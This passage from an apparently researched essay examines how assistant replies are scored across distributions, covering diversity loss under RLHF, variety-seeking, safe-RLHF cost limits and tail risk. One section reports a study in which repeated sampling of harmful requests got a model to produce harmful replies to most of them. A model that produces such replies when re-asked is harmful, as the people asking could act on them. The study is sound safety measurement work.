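where the sum runs over the replies, uᵢ is the quality of reply i, and newᵢ is 1 if the reply differs in substance from all earlier ones and 0 if it does not. Unlike the expected maximum, this formula adds up the value of every new reply, so it suits someone who is collecting ideas better than someone who needs one good answer. With a patience of 0.8, an assistant that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores only about 2.2 out of 10. When patience is close to zero, only the first reply counts.

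### Training a model for later selection

If someone will select among a model's replies, a designer can train the model to account for that selection. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a method for this. It uses *best-of-N sampling*, in which a system generates N replies and keeps the one that scores highest on a chosen reward. The method scores a model by the rewards it earns after this selection, which is done separately for each kind of user.

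In one experiment, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct for two kinds of users, one who wants replies of length 50 and one who wants length 150. Each reward falls with the square of the distance from its target:

r₁ = −((length − 50)/256)²

r₂ = −((length − 150)/256)².

The average of the two rewards is highest at length 100, which is wrong for both users. Ordinary training on this average produced a model that wrote only medium-length replies. Training for the best of two or four replies produced a model that wrote both short and long ones, so best-of-N sampling could select a suitable reply for either user. The lengths moved further toward the two extremes when the training assumed more candidates.

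Takakura and colleagues also calculate the best policy for a simple case of the same form as the example with levels 2 and 8. For two independent candidates, the best policy gives every level between 2 and 8 the same probability. In the example, this scores 4, whereas two middle replies and two random extremes each score 1. With three candidates, the best policy favors the ends of the range and scores about 6.8, compared with 5.5 for random extremes. Under the best policy, the share of replies within one level of 2 or 8 is 33% for two candidates, 62% for three and 89% for eight.

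A model trained this way is worse for a user who sees only one reply. In the example, a single reply from the policy for two candidates scores −2 on average, 3 points lower than the middle reply. Takakura and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained a model for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method gave better combinations of the two rewards than ordinary training with best-of-four sampling, but had no advantage without selection.

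Independent candidates are also inefficient. In the example, two of them score at most 4, while a planned pair at levels 2 and 8 scores 10. An assistant that writes both candidates together can make sure they differ.

### How preference training narrows replies

Most assistants go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. There is good evidence that this training makes replies less diverse, though most of that evidence concerns variety in content.

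In an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, with the same model after RLHF. For each of 500 prompts, they sampled 16 replies at temperature 1 and measured how much these differed in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted each other. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of replies to the same prompt. On some measures, it also made replies to different prompts more alike. The measures do not track detail or warmth, and the wording measure corrects for length.

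Later evidence also suggests that the preference stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity, while direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model, reduced it. After preference training, all sampled answers had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's replies, a measure of how unpredictable they are, fell continuously during RLHF. This fall does not show whether the model lost variety in wording, content or style. Supervised fine-tuning has a less consistent effect. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026),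 it can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

Two explanations concern the people who compare the replies. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, so training rewards the most typical replies. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people disagree, RLHF greatly over-represents the majority.

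The second effect applies to attribute levels as much as to content. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a terse reply to an exhaustive one, and that the model initially writes both equally often. A standard reward model then gives the terse reply a lead of ln(0.6/0.4). RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model, and the best policy under this penalty has the odds

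(0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, the odds of a terse reply are about 58 to 1, so the model writes tersely 98% of the time. Offering several independent candidates to choose from is then nearly useless for the user who wants level 2 or level 8. It takes two candidates from an even mix to match a single middle reply, but 41 from this model.

Two studies from 2025 measured how varied finished models' replies are, without separating the effect of preference training from other causes. NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that should produce many different answers, such as a request for a riddle. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 gave fewer than three distinct answers in ten tries on average. Eight answers from the researchers were more diverse than most models' answers. The benchmark deliberately measures variety in content, so it counts two replies as different only if someone who has seen one would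 benefit from seeing the other. The researchers argue that differences in style, tone or length add little. This standard is reasonable for riddles, but it would miss the difference between a terse and an exhaustive explanation of the same tax rule.

A model that gives more distinct answers is not necessarily more useful. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most, 6.74 out of ten, but scored only 2.81 on the patience formula. Gemma-2-2b gave 5.66 distinct answers and had the highest score, 4.63.

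*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Each reply was converted into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and these lists were compared on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same prompt was above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

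These figures probably overstate how little the replies vary in content. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas also exceeded 0.8, because replies to the same prompt share a topic and often a style. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same prompts.

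Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the 750 replies compared time to a river. Five of the models wrote most of the 132 replies that offered several metaphors. When every metaphor was counted, the replies were as diverse as if they had used about six comparisons equally often. Among replies that gave a single metaphor, the equivalent number was only 1.9. So some models offer several ideas within one reply, while their separate replies are much alike.

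This suggests the simple remedy of asking for several candidates at once. In *verbalized sampling*, the model lists several replies with a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method, the system then draws one reply from the list according to these probabilities. The system could instead show the user the whole list as a menu.

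The stated probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with verbalized sampling. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. Raising the temperature is a less promising way to get variety. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work that found higher temperature was only weakly related to novelty and more strongly related to incoherence.

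None of these measures tracks how much the level of detail or warmth varies between replies. If preference training also reduces this variation, it may help a per-reply user whose favourite level is near the model's usual one. It would hurt a user who wants to choose between levels, and an average-level user who needs a mixture.

### Variety over time

A user may also want a different kind of reply because of the replies that came before. McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, published as a journal article in 1982, models this for soft drinks. In the model, people accumulate an *inventory* of each attribute, such as sweetness, as they consume products that contain it. The inventory shrinks over time as the body processes the attribute or the memory fades. The preference for product k is

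−Σⱼ wⱼ(Iⱼ + xₖⱼ − Lⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the attributes, Iⱼ is the current inventory of attribute j, xₖⱼ is the amount in product k, Lⱼ is the ideal inventory and wⱼ is the attribute's importance. After each choice, the new inventory is

λⱼ(Iⱼ + xₖⱼ),

where λⱼ is the share that remains until the next occasion. A person with a high inventory of sweetness prefers something less sweet, and wants sweetness again once the inventory has fallen.

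McAlister tested the model on the soft-drink diaries of 36 business students. She fitted it to the first 50 days and used it to predict choices in the last 30. It predicted them better than a model that treated each choice as independent, even though she had set λ to ½ for every person and attribute. In *Satiation and switching*, Sarigöllü (1998) later developed a way to estimate λ from purchase data.

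The model lies between the per-reply and average-level criteria. If λ is zero, only the current reply matters. If λ is above zero, one reply can partly make up for another, but older replies count for less. Suppose detail is the only attribute, its weight is 1, the ideal inventory is 10 and λ is ½. The long-run average scores are as follows.

| Pattern of replies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always level 5 | 0 |
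| Level 2 and level 8 in turn | −4 |
| Level 2 or level 8 at random | −12 |
| Always level 2, or always level 8 | −36 |

Alternating between the extremes is much better than using only one of them, but a steady level 5 is better still. So if the assistant can write moderate replies, satiation alone is no reason to vary the level of detail. Satiation matters more when attributes come in fixed bundles, as in soft drinks. Jokes are similar, since a milder pun gives little relief to someone who has just heard three.

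The model also shows a weakness of averages. In McAlister's example, a person who has had a lot of sweetness chooses something that is not sweet, then chooses something very sweet once their inventory of sweetness has fallen. A prediction based on their average inventory would be a moderately sweet product both times, and it would be wrong both times.

### Choosing variety in advance

Users may overestimate how much variety they want if a designer asks them, since people seem to do this when they choose in advance. Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, had students choose snacks for three separate days. Of those who chose all three snacks in advance, 64% picked three different ones, compared with 9% of those who chose one snack each day.

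In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) repeated the experiment with 378 students, six kinds of snack and a week between snacks. The two main groups chose as follows:

| When the students chose | One kind of snack | Two kinds | Three kinds | Mean number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each week | 46% | 46% | 8% | 1.61 |
| All in advance | 18% | 38% | 45% | 2.27 |

When students who chose each week were reminded of their earlier choices, the result barely changed (1.66 kinds), so forgetting explains little of the difference. Students also did not vary their snacks mainly to find out which they liked, because those who tasted every snack before choosing in advance still picked 2.29 kinds.

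Read and Loewenstein also asked students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer a different snack. Of the 37 who changed their minds at least once, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. The students could not exchange their snacks, so their answers had no consequences, but the answers suggest that the planned variety was partly a mistake.

The experiments support two explanations. One is that people planning ahead treat a week as much shorter than it is, and expect to be tired of a snack when they won't be. In a test with hypothetical choices, students who planned snacks for three consecutive days and then for three consecutive weeks chose an average of 1.90 kinds for the weeks. Those who planned the weeks first, with no days to compare them to, chose 2.17.

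The other explanation is that people diversify whenever they make several choices together. At Halloween, Read and Loewenstein offered children two kinds of chocolate bar. All 13 children who took two bars at one house took one of each kind. Of 25 children who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, only 12 took both kinds. The houses were less than a minute apart, and the children had no chance to eat the first bar before choosing the second, so satiation cannot explain the difference.

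Asking users afterwards may overstate how much they enjoyed varied replies. *A Variety of Effects* (Brown and Feinberg, 2004) discusses earlier findings that people remember varied sequences more favorably, even though they often enjoy the less-liked items in them less than their favorites.

Snacks eaten a week apart are an imperfect model for an assistant's replies, which may be seconds apart. Users could really tire of similar replies that close together, and students who imagined eating all three snacks at once wanted even more variety, an average of 2.6 kinds. The results are most relevant to a settings page where users decide once how varied their replies should be for months. Such a page combines many future choices into one, and people who chose in advance this way asked for more variety than they later wanted. A button that requests a different version of the current reply avoids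 this problem because the user decides after seeing the reply.

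## The cost of occasional extreme replies

Suppose an assistant writes 99 of every 100 replies at detail level 5 and one at level 10, and the user's utility is 10 minus the squared distance from level 5. The average level is 5.05, so the average-level criterion gives

10 − 0.05² = 9.9975.

The extreme reply alone is worth 10 − 25 = −15, so the per-reply criterion gives

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−15) = 9.75.

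Both scores are close to a perfect 10, but the per-reply user loses a hundred times as much as the average-level user. If a share p of replies is d levels too high, the per-reply loss is pd² and the average-level loss is p²d². The first is 1/p times the second, so the ratio grows as these replies become rarer.

If the extreme reply does real damage and is worth −1000, the per-reply score falls to 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so one bad reply outweighs 99 perfect ones. The average level is still 5.05 and the average-level score is still 9.9975, because that criterion doesn't use the utility of level 10. An assistant that always writes at level 6 scores 9 on both criteria, and the per-reply user should prefer it if the extreme reply is worth less than −90.

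The session criterion also dilutes the effect of an extreme reply. If one reply in a session of ten is at level 10 and the other nine are at level 5, the average is 5.5 and the session loses 0.25 points.

### Finding rare replies

If one reply in 100 were extreme, a user who sends ten prompts a day would get about 36 extreme replies a year. If only one in 10,000 were extreme, the user would still have a 31% chance of getting at least one within the year. At that lower rate, a tester would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one, although a few hundred are usually enough to estimate the average level.

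Testing each prompt once is especially misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same harmful requests to five models. In a single try at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 tries per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues also estimate the probability of a harmful reply by sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for how much more likely that model was to give each reply. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

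Extremely long replies are a similar problem. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure how likely a model is to write one. They describe such replies as rare under ordinary prompts and invisible in average-case tests. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the longest replies, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach replies that occur once in a thousand prompts. They found extremely long replies in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts are artificial, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not show how often a real user would get such a reply.

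### Safety compensation

Safety training has run into the same problem with averages. The method of *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. A reply with a cost above 0 counts as unsafe. Training maximises the average reward R while keeping the average cost C within a limit:

maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ 0.

In practice, the training algorithm maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises λ while the average cost is too high and lowers it otherwise. At any moment, the model is therefore trained on a linear combination of reward and cost, so a reply with a cost of −5 fully offsets one with a cost of 5.

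*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes *safety compensation*, in which safe replies offset unsafe ones in the average. In its example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model passes, although its second reply is unsafe.

The per-reply criterion requires a score that measures how much each reply matters to the user. Scoring every reply before averaging the costs does not guarantee this. A reply with a cost of −10 may be hardly better for anyone than one with a cost of −1, so the extra nine points should not offset harm in other replies.

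Peng and colleagues' remedy is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging. The penalty is then

E[max(C, 0)],

which is 2.5 in the example. In the opposite order, max(E[C], 0), it would be zero.

The training method *Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO) uses cost to divide each batch of replies into safe and unsafe. It trains the model for helpfulness alone on safe replies, and for helpfulness minus λ times the cost on unsafe ones, where λ grows with the average violation and never falls. If λ could grow without limit, the only acceptable model would be one with no unsafe replies. In practice λ has a cap, so the method penalizes harm instead of forbidding it. It also averages the violations, so one reply with a cost of 100 counts as much as 100 replies with a cost of 1.

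Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method based on direct preference optimisation that also limits the expected cost.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe replies, by cost model | Safe replies, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
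| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Imitation only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

In the Safe RLHF rows, low-cost replies offset unsafe ones in the average. The Llama model's average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet the cost model rated 23% of its replies unsafe. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the average limit although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make it safer, while training with the rectified penalty reduced the number of unsafe replies.

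RePO also lowered the average cost, so some of its advantage comes from a general shift toward safety rather than a shorter tail. The cost model that rated the replies was also used in training. GPT-4's ratings, mostly on other prompts, are a useful check. They are much lower for every method, but RePO still ranks first.

### High-confidence limits

Another weakness of a limit on the average cost is that the designer can only estimate that average from a sample of replies. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* by training against a pessimistic estimate of the average cost, then testing the finished model on prompts they had set aside. If the upper end of a confidence interval for the average cost is above the limit, the procedure returns no model.

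In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the new method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. In single runs at five increasingly strict limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged the new method's replies less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

The guarantee covers only sampling error in the average. Suppose a model's replies have costs of −10 and 5 equally often. The standard deviation is 7.5, so with 4,000 test prompts the upper end of a one-sided 90% interval is about −2.35. The model passes easily even though half its replies are unsafe, and a larger test would make it pass by a wider margin.

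Two later papers extend the average limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits the expected cost over a continuing series of interactions, with later costs counting for less. The limit applies to a user's whole history, so low costs can offset high ones within it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training, not just the final one, to meet the harmlessness limits, which matters when the people who give feedback have to read the replies.

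### Comparing whole distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with *first-order stochastic dominance*. A new model dominates a reference model if, for every cost level, it is no more likely to exceed that level. Equivalently, if each model's replies are sorted from safest to most harmful, the new model's reply is at least as safe at every rank. A model whose replies cost −10 and 5 equally often does not dominate one whose replies always cost 0, because the more harmful half of its replies cost 5 instead of 0.

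Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues use a weaker condition than dominance in training. It averages the improvement over all ranks, counting ranks where the new model is more harmful as zero, and requires an average of at least 10. Against a reference that always costs 0, a model whose replies cost −20 half the time and 5 the other half meets the condition with an average of exactly 10, even though half of its replies have become more harmful. They state that their guarantee holds only if the ignored increases in harm vanish, and report that these typically approach zero by the end of training.

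A designer can also give some ranks more weight than others. Putting all the weight on the most harmful replies gives *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of replies. Safe replies outside that fraction then can't compensate for the harmful ones in it.

In tests with Qwen2.5-3B, the choice of weights mattered more than the switch to dominance. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's replies safe, compared with 97% for the CVaR version, 92% for equal weights and 88% for a version that uses a single rank. The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst replies, so a designer who compared averages would have chosen the wrong model for a user who fears the worst replies. On adversarial prompts from outside the training data, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the CVaR model only slightly more often than Safe RLHF (28.6%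 to 24.9%, with the rest ties). The reward model also rated the CVaR model less helpful than Safe RLHF.

### The mean of the worst replies

The opening example shows how CVaR depends on the chosen fraction. If one reply in 100 is worth −1000 and the others are worth 10, the mean of the worst 1% is −1000. The mean of the worst 10% is (−1000 + 9 × 10)/10 = −91. The mean of all replies, which is the per-reply score, is −0.1.

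Any fraction below 100% therefore adds caution beyond the per-reply criterion. If −1000 accurately measures the harm, the per-reply criterion already counts that harm in full, and a user who accepts expected utility has no reason to count it again. CVaR is more useful when the designer suspects that the scores understate the harm of disasters.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, suggest setting the fraction low for medical or legal advice and high for casual conversation and creative writing, where too much caution can make replies less helpful or less diverse. They train a single model that takes the fraction as an input, so a user can change it without retraining.

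On a safety task with the small model Pythia-70M, each reply's score was its measured harmfulness with the sign reversed, so higher scores were safer. The mean score of the worst 20% of replies was −2.83 for the untrained model, 5.57 for a model trained on the worst 90%, and 8.54 for the adjustable model. Over the worst 80%, the last two averaged 8.74 and 9.19, so most of the difference between them was in the very worst replies. Caution did little to lower scores on this task. When the task was to write positive film reviews, a model trained on the worst 10% averaged 0.79 over the worst 80% of its reviews, against 0.89 for one trained on the worst 90%. But the scores varied so much between training runs that this is weak evidence that caution lowers them.

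Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. This protects the user from an unlucky reply to a prompt that the model usually handles well, but a low cost on one prompt can still offset a high cost on another. If one prompt always gets a reply with a cost of −10 and another always gets one with a cost of 5, their CVaRs are also −10 and 5, and the average is −2.5 again. *SHARP* (2026), an evaluation of social harms, instead reports the mean risk on the worst 5% of prompts, which would reveal a kind of question that the model always answers badly.

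### Giving poor replies more weight

Another approach changes the score of each reply and leaves the averaging alone. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the utility function

u = ln σ(r − r_ref), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the reply's reward and r_ref is the reward of a reference reply that is good enough for the same prompt. Under the standard model of preferences, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers the reply to the reference, so u is the logarithm of that probability.

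The function is nearly straight below the reference and nearly flat above it. A reply 10 points above the reference scores about 0, one at the reference scores −0.69, and one 10 points below scores −10. If one reply is 10 points above the reference and another is 10 points below, their average score is −5, much worse than the −0.69 for two replies at the reference, although the average reward is the same. The function is a smooth version of Peng and colleagues' penalty, which is also flat on the good side and straight on the bad side.

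Training with raw rewards, by contrast, strongly favors improving replies that are already good. Suppose people prefer one reply to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a standard penalty for moving away from the original model, training with raw rewards multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first's by about 10, while training with the transformed rewards multiplies it by only 1.01.

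The transformation also limits how much a high reward on one attribute can make up for a low reward on another. For example, one reply could beat the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but training on the transformed rewards favors the first reply by a factor of about 1.8.

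Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with transformed and untransformed rewards. At every distance from the original model, the transformed rewards produced more replies that beat those of the original. They also produced fewer replies with very low or very high rewards. The model made less use of tricks that reward models score highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a therapist. The reference reward has to fit the prompt, because using the same one for every prompt made the results worse than no transformation.

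Because the function is linear below the reference, a reply 100 points below it counts only about ten times as much as one 10 points below. The transformation gives poor replies more weight than good ones, but it gives disastrous replies no weight beyond what the reward model already gives them.

### Is a penalty on each reply brittle?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for keeping the limit on the average. Enforcing safety on every sample, they write, would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". Their own penalty is

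λ · max(E[C] − d, 0),

where d is the limit. The averaging comes first, so the penalty is zero whenever the average cost is acceptable.

They are right that no model can exactly meet a strict constraint, under which no possible reply may be unsafe. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so training would keep correcting whichever violation is currently the largest. But RePO's penalty is the average of violations rather than the maximum, so a single strange reply with a probability of one in a billion barely changes it.

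Errors in the cost model are a better reason to worry. Suppose a safe reply has a true cost of −1, and the cost model is equally likely to overstate or understate it by 3, giving an estimate of 2 or −4. These estimates average to the correct value of −1, but the rectified penalties, 2 and 0, average to 1, so the assistant learns to avoid a harmless reply.

Pandit and colleagues show that such errors can be large. In their test, the cost model from Safe RLHF marked only 94 of 1,000 replies by the Safe RLHF model as safe, while human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. On a benchmark that mixes harmless questions containing alarming words with harmful ones, scores based on this cost model were 0.07 and 0.32 for two sets of replies, while scores based on human judgement were 0.89 and 0.92. A penalty on each reply works only if the scores it uses are accurate. Averaging over many replies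 would not have corrected these errors, because they mostly went in one direction.

Peng and colleagues trained models with RePO using Safe RLHF's published cost model, and GPT-4 still rated more of the RePO models' replies safe than those of the two methods with average limits. Helpfulness did not fall. This is evidence against the claim that enforcing a limit on each reply must fail, although they tested only two small models. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the method of Pandit and colleagues beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness by 677 to 455, with 40 ties. But it also had a better cost model, so the result does not show that limiting the average is the better choice. Their main comparisons do not include RePO.

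Their cost model also makes the limit on average cost much stricter than it looks. The model is a classifier that scores replies between 0 and 1, so no reply can score −10, and most of the compensation between replies disappears. If safe replies score near 0 and unsafe ones near 1, the average cost is roughly the share of unsafe replies, and a limit of 0.05 allows about one in 20. The drawback is that a slightly unsafe reply and a catastrophic one can both score close to 1.

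### When nothing can make up for the reply

All these methods weigh bad replies against other replies in some way. In two situations, later replies have no chance to compensate at all.

A single extreme reply can do lasting harm if it leads to an irreversible action. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, gets a careless yes and takes both. Even if the next 99 replies are cautious enough to restore the average level of caution, the user's health may not recover. The same problem arises if the assistant itself deletes files or sends a message. A correction can still prevent the harm if it arrives before the user acts. Excessive detail is usually easier to recover from, since the user can skim a reply that is far too long.

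The risk from occasional extreme replies grows as a user receives more replies, whereas a longer history usually helps a user whose utility applies to the average. If one reply in 10,000 leads to irreversible harm, a user who sends ten prompts a day has a 31% chance of suffering it within one year and an 84% chance within five.

In the second situation, the user quits after the first extreme reply. The earlier assistant, which writes one reply in 100 at level 10, worth −15, provides 99 good replies on average before the user quits, for a total utility of 99 × 10 − 15 = 975. An assistant that always writes at level 6 keeps the user and provides a total utility of 3,650 × 9 = 32,850 over a year. If a lost user gets no further benefit, the first assistant is better over the year only when its extreme replies are rarer than about one in 17,000.

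This resembles the delivery robot that earns nothing more once someone has destroyed it. The company may also fail to notice the problem. After 100 replies each, 63% of the users have left, and those who remain have received only replies at level 5, so their average level is perfect. Some users may stay but trust the assistant less, which is harder to detect.

Unlike the average-level criterion, the per-reply criterion can include these losses if the designer adds them to the score of the reply that causes them. A score of −15 covers only the annoyance of reading a reply at level 10. If that reply makes the user quit at the start of the year, the user also loses up to 36,500 points of future utility.

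### When the extreme reply is the right one

Removing every extreme reply would be a mistake, because some prompts need one. Suppose the attribute is caution, and one prompt in 100 comes from a user about to mix two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas. That prompt needs a blunt warning at level 10, and the others need level 5. Let the utility of a reply be 10 minus the squared distance between its level and the level the prompt needs.

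An assistant that gives the warning when it is needed scores 10 on the per-reply criterion, while one that always writes at level 5 scores 9.75, or −0.1 if a missing warning is worth −1000. These are the same scores as at the start, but now the assistant with the occasional extreme reply is the better one. Its distribution of levels is the same as before, with 99 replies at level 5 and one at level 10. Penalising rare levels would train the warnings away, so any method for controlling the tail has to measure how badly a reply serves the prompt rather than how unusual its level is.

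The assistant will not always know whether a prompt is dangerous. An unnecessary warning scores −15 instead of 10, so it costs 25 points, and a missing one costs 1,010. If q is the probability of danger, the warning is worthwhile when

1010q > 25(1 − q),

that is, when q is above about 2.4%. Near that threshold, about 40 of every 41 warnings turn out to be unnecessary, and the per-reply user is still better off with them.

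## How people judge a series of experiences

Both criteria give every reply the same weight, regardless of order. Suppose a user scores the five replies in one session 8, 8, 2, 8 and 8 out of 10, and those in another 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2. Both sessions have a mean score of 6.8, so they tie on the per-reply criterion. They also tie on the average-level criterion if the second session contains the same replies in a different order. But a user looking back may well prefer the first session because it ended better.

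In most research on such judgments, people score each part of an experience and then the whole. These scores are already utilities, so researchers can use them to test whether overall satisfaction equals the mean score of the parts, as the per-reply criterion implies. Testing the average-level criterion would also require measuring attribute levels, such as the amount of detail in each reply, which none of the studies described here did.

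### Single turns and whole conversations

*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) uses 40 written conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and treats the recommender as the system. Five annotators from a pool of 32 rated each conversation. They first rated the relevance of three of the recommender's turns from 1 to 3, then gave an overall impression from 1 to 5. They could not change their earlier answers.

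The relevance of a single turn had an average correlation of 0.56 with the overall impression, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. A regression on relevance accounted for 57%, probably because it used all three turns together. Annotators also judged from the whole conversation whether the recommender completed the task, and that judgment alone accounted for 69%.

Conversations with a bad turn could still satisfy annotators overall. Of the turns they considered irrelevant, 43% were in conversations rated satisfactory overall, compared with 96% of the relevant turns. Success in the final turn had more weight than success in earlier ones. But a person who wants a film usually stops asking after getting a good suggestion, so the last turn is often also the best turn and the one that completes the task. It is therefore unclear from the study whether annotators valued the final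 turn because it came last, because it was the best, or because it completed the task.

*Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) describes a laboratory study in which people worked on complex web search tasks that took several queries. Satisfaction with the session correlated mostly with the last query. For a single query, the average or maximum usefulness of the documents a person opened predicted satisfaction better than the relevance of the top results.

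The same study found that satisfaction with one query depended on the other queries in the session, which may have set an anchor or raised expectations. This finding fits poorly with the per-reply criterion, which assumes that a reply with given attribute levels has the same utility whatever came before it.

A designer can still score each reply separately but allow for the importance of recent steps by giving later scores more weight. According to *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024), search metrics that do this have had the strongest correlations with user satisfaction. If each reply has 0.8 times the weight of the next one, the session with the bad reply in the middle scores 6.9 and the one with the bad reply at the end scores 6.2.

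Who gives the ratings also matters. Siro and colleagues' annotators read other people's conversations. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), annotators rated the turns, while users rated the whole dialogues. A weak correlation between the turn and dialogue ratings could mean that users do not judge a dialogue by averaging its turns, or that annotators and users disagree about what a good turn is.

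*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 assistant replies that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5 in their own conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. When a language model judged the replies without information about the user's past ratings, its scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the users' scores. The correlation rose to 0.36 when the model had a summary of each user's earlier ratings and its scores were corrected for how generously that user rates. Even a designer who is sure that utility applies to each reply will therefore find it hard to predict.

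Wang and colleagues suggest that a few key turns may dominate the final experience, but they do not test this. The second dataset they use has ratings of whole sessions but no comparable ratings of single turns. Researchers would need both kinds of rating from the same users to find out whether the mean, the worst, the best or the last reply predicts satisfaction most accurately.

Logs without ratings are a poor substitute. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) had a language model score replies in programming conversations, and checked the scores by hand against what users wrote next, counting thanks as satisfaction and complaints about errors as dissatisfaction. The two methods agreed in more than 87% of cases. However, no message follows the last reply of a conversation, so this check can't be done for the reply that seems to matter most.

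### Peaks, endings and duration

Psychologists have studied the same problem with pain, which people can report from moment to moment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students put the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found painful. Half did the long trial first. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

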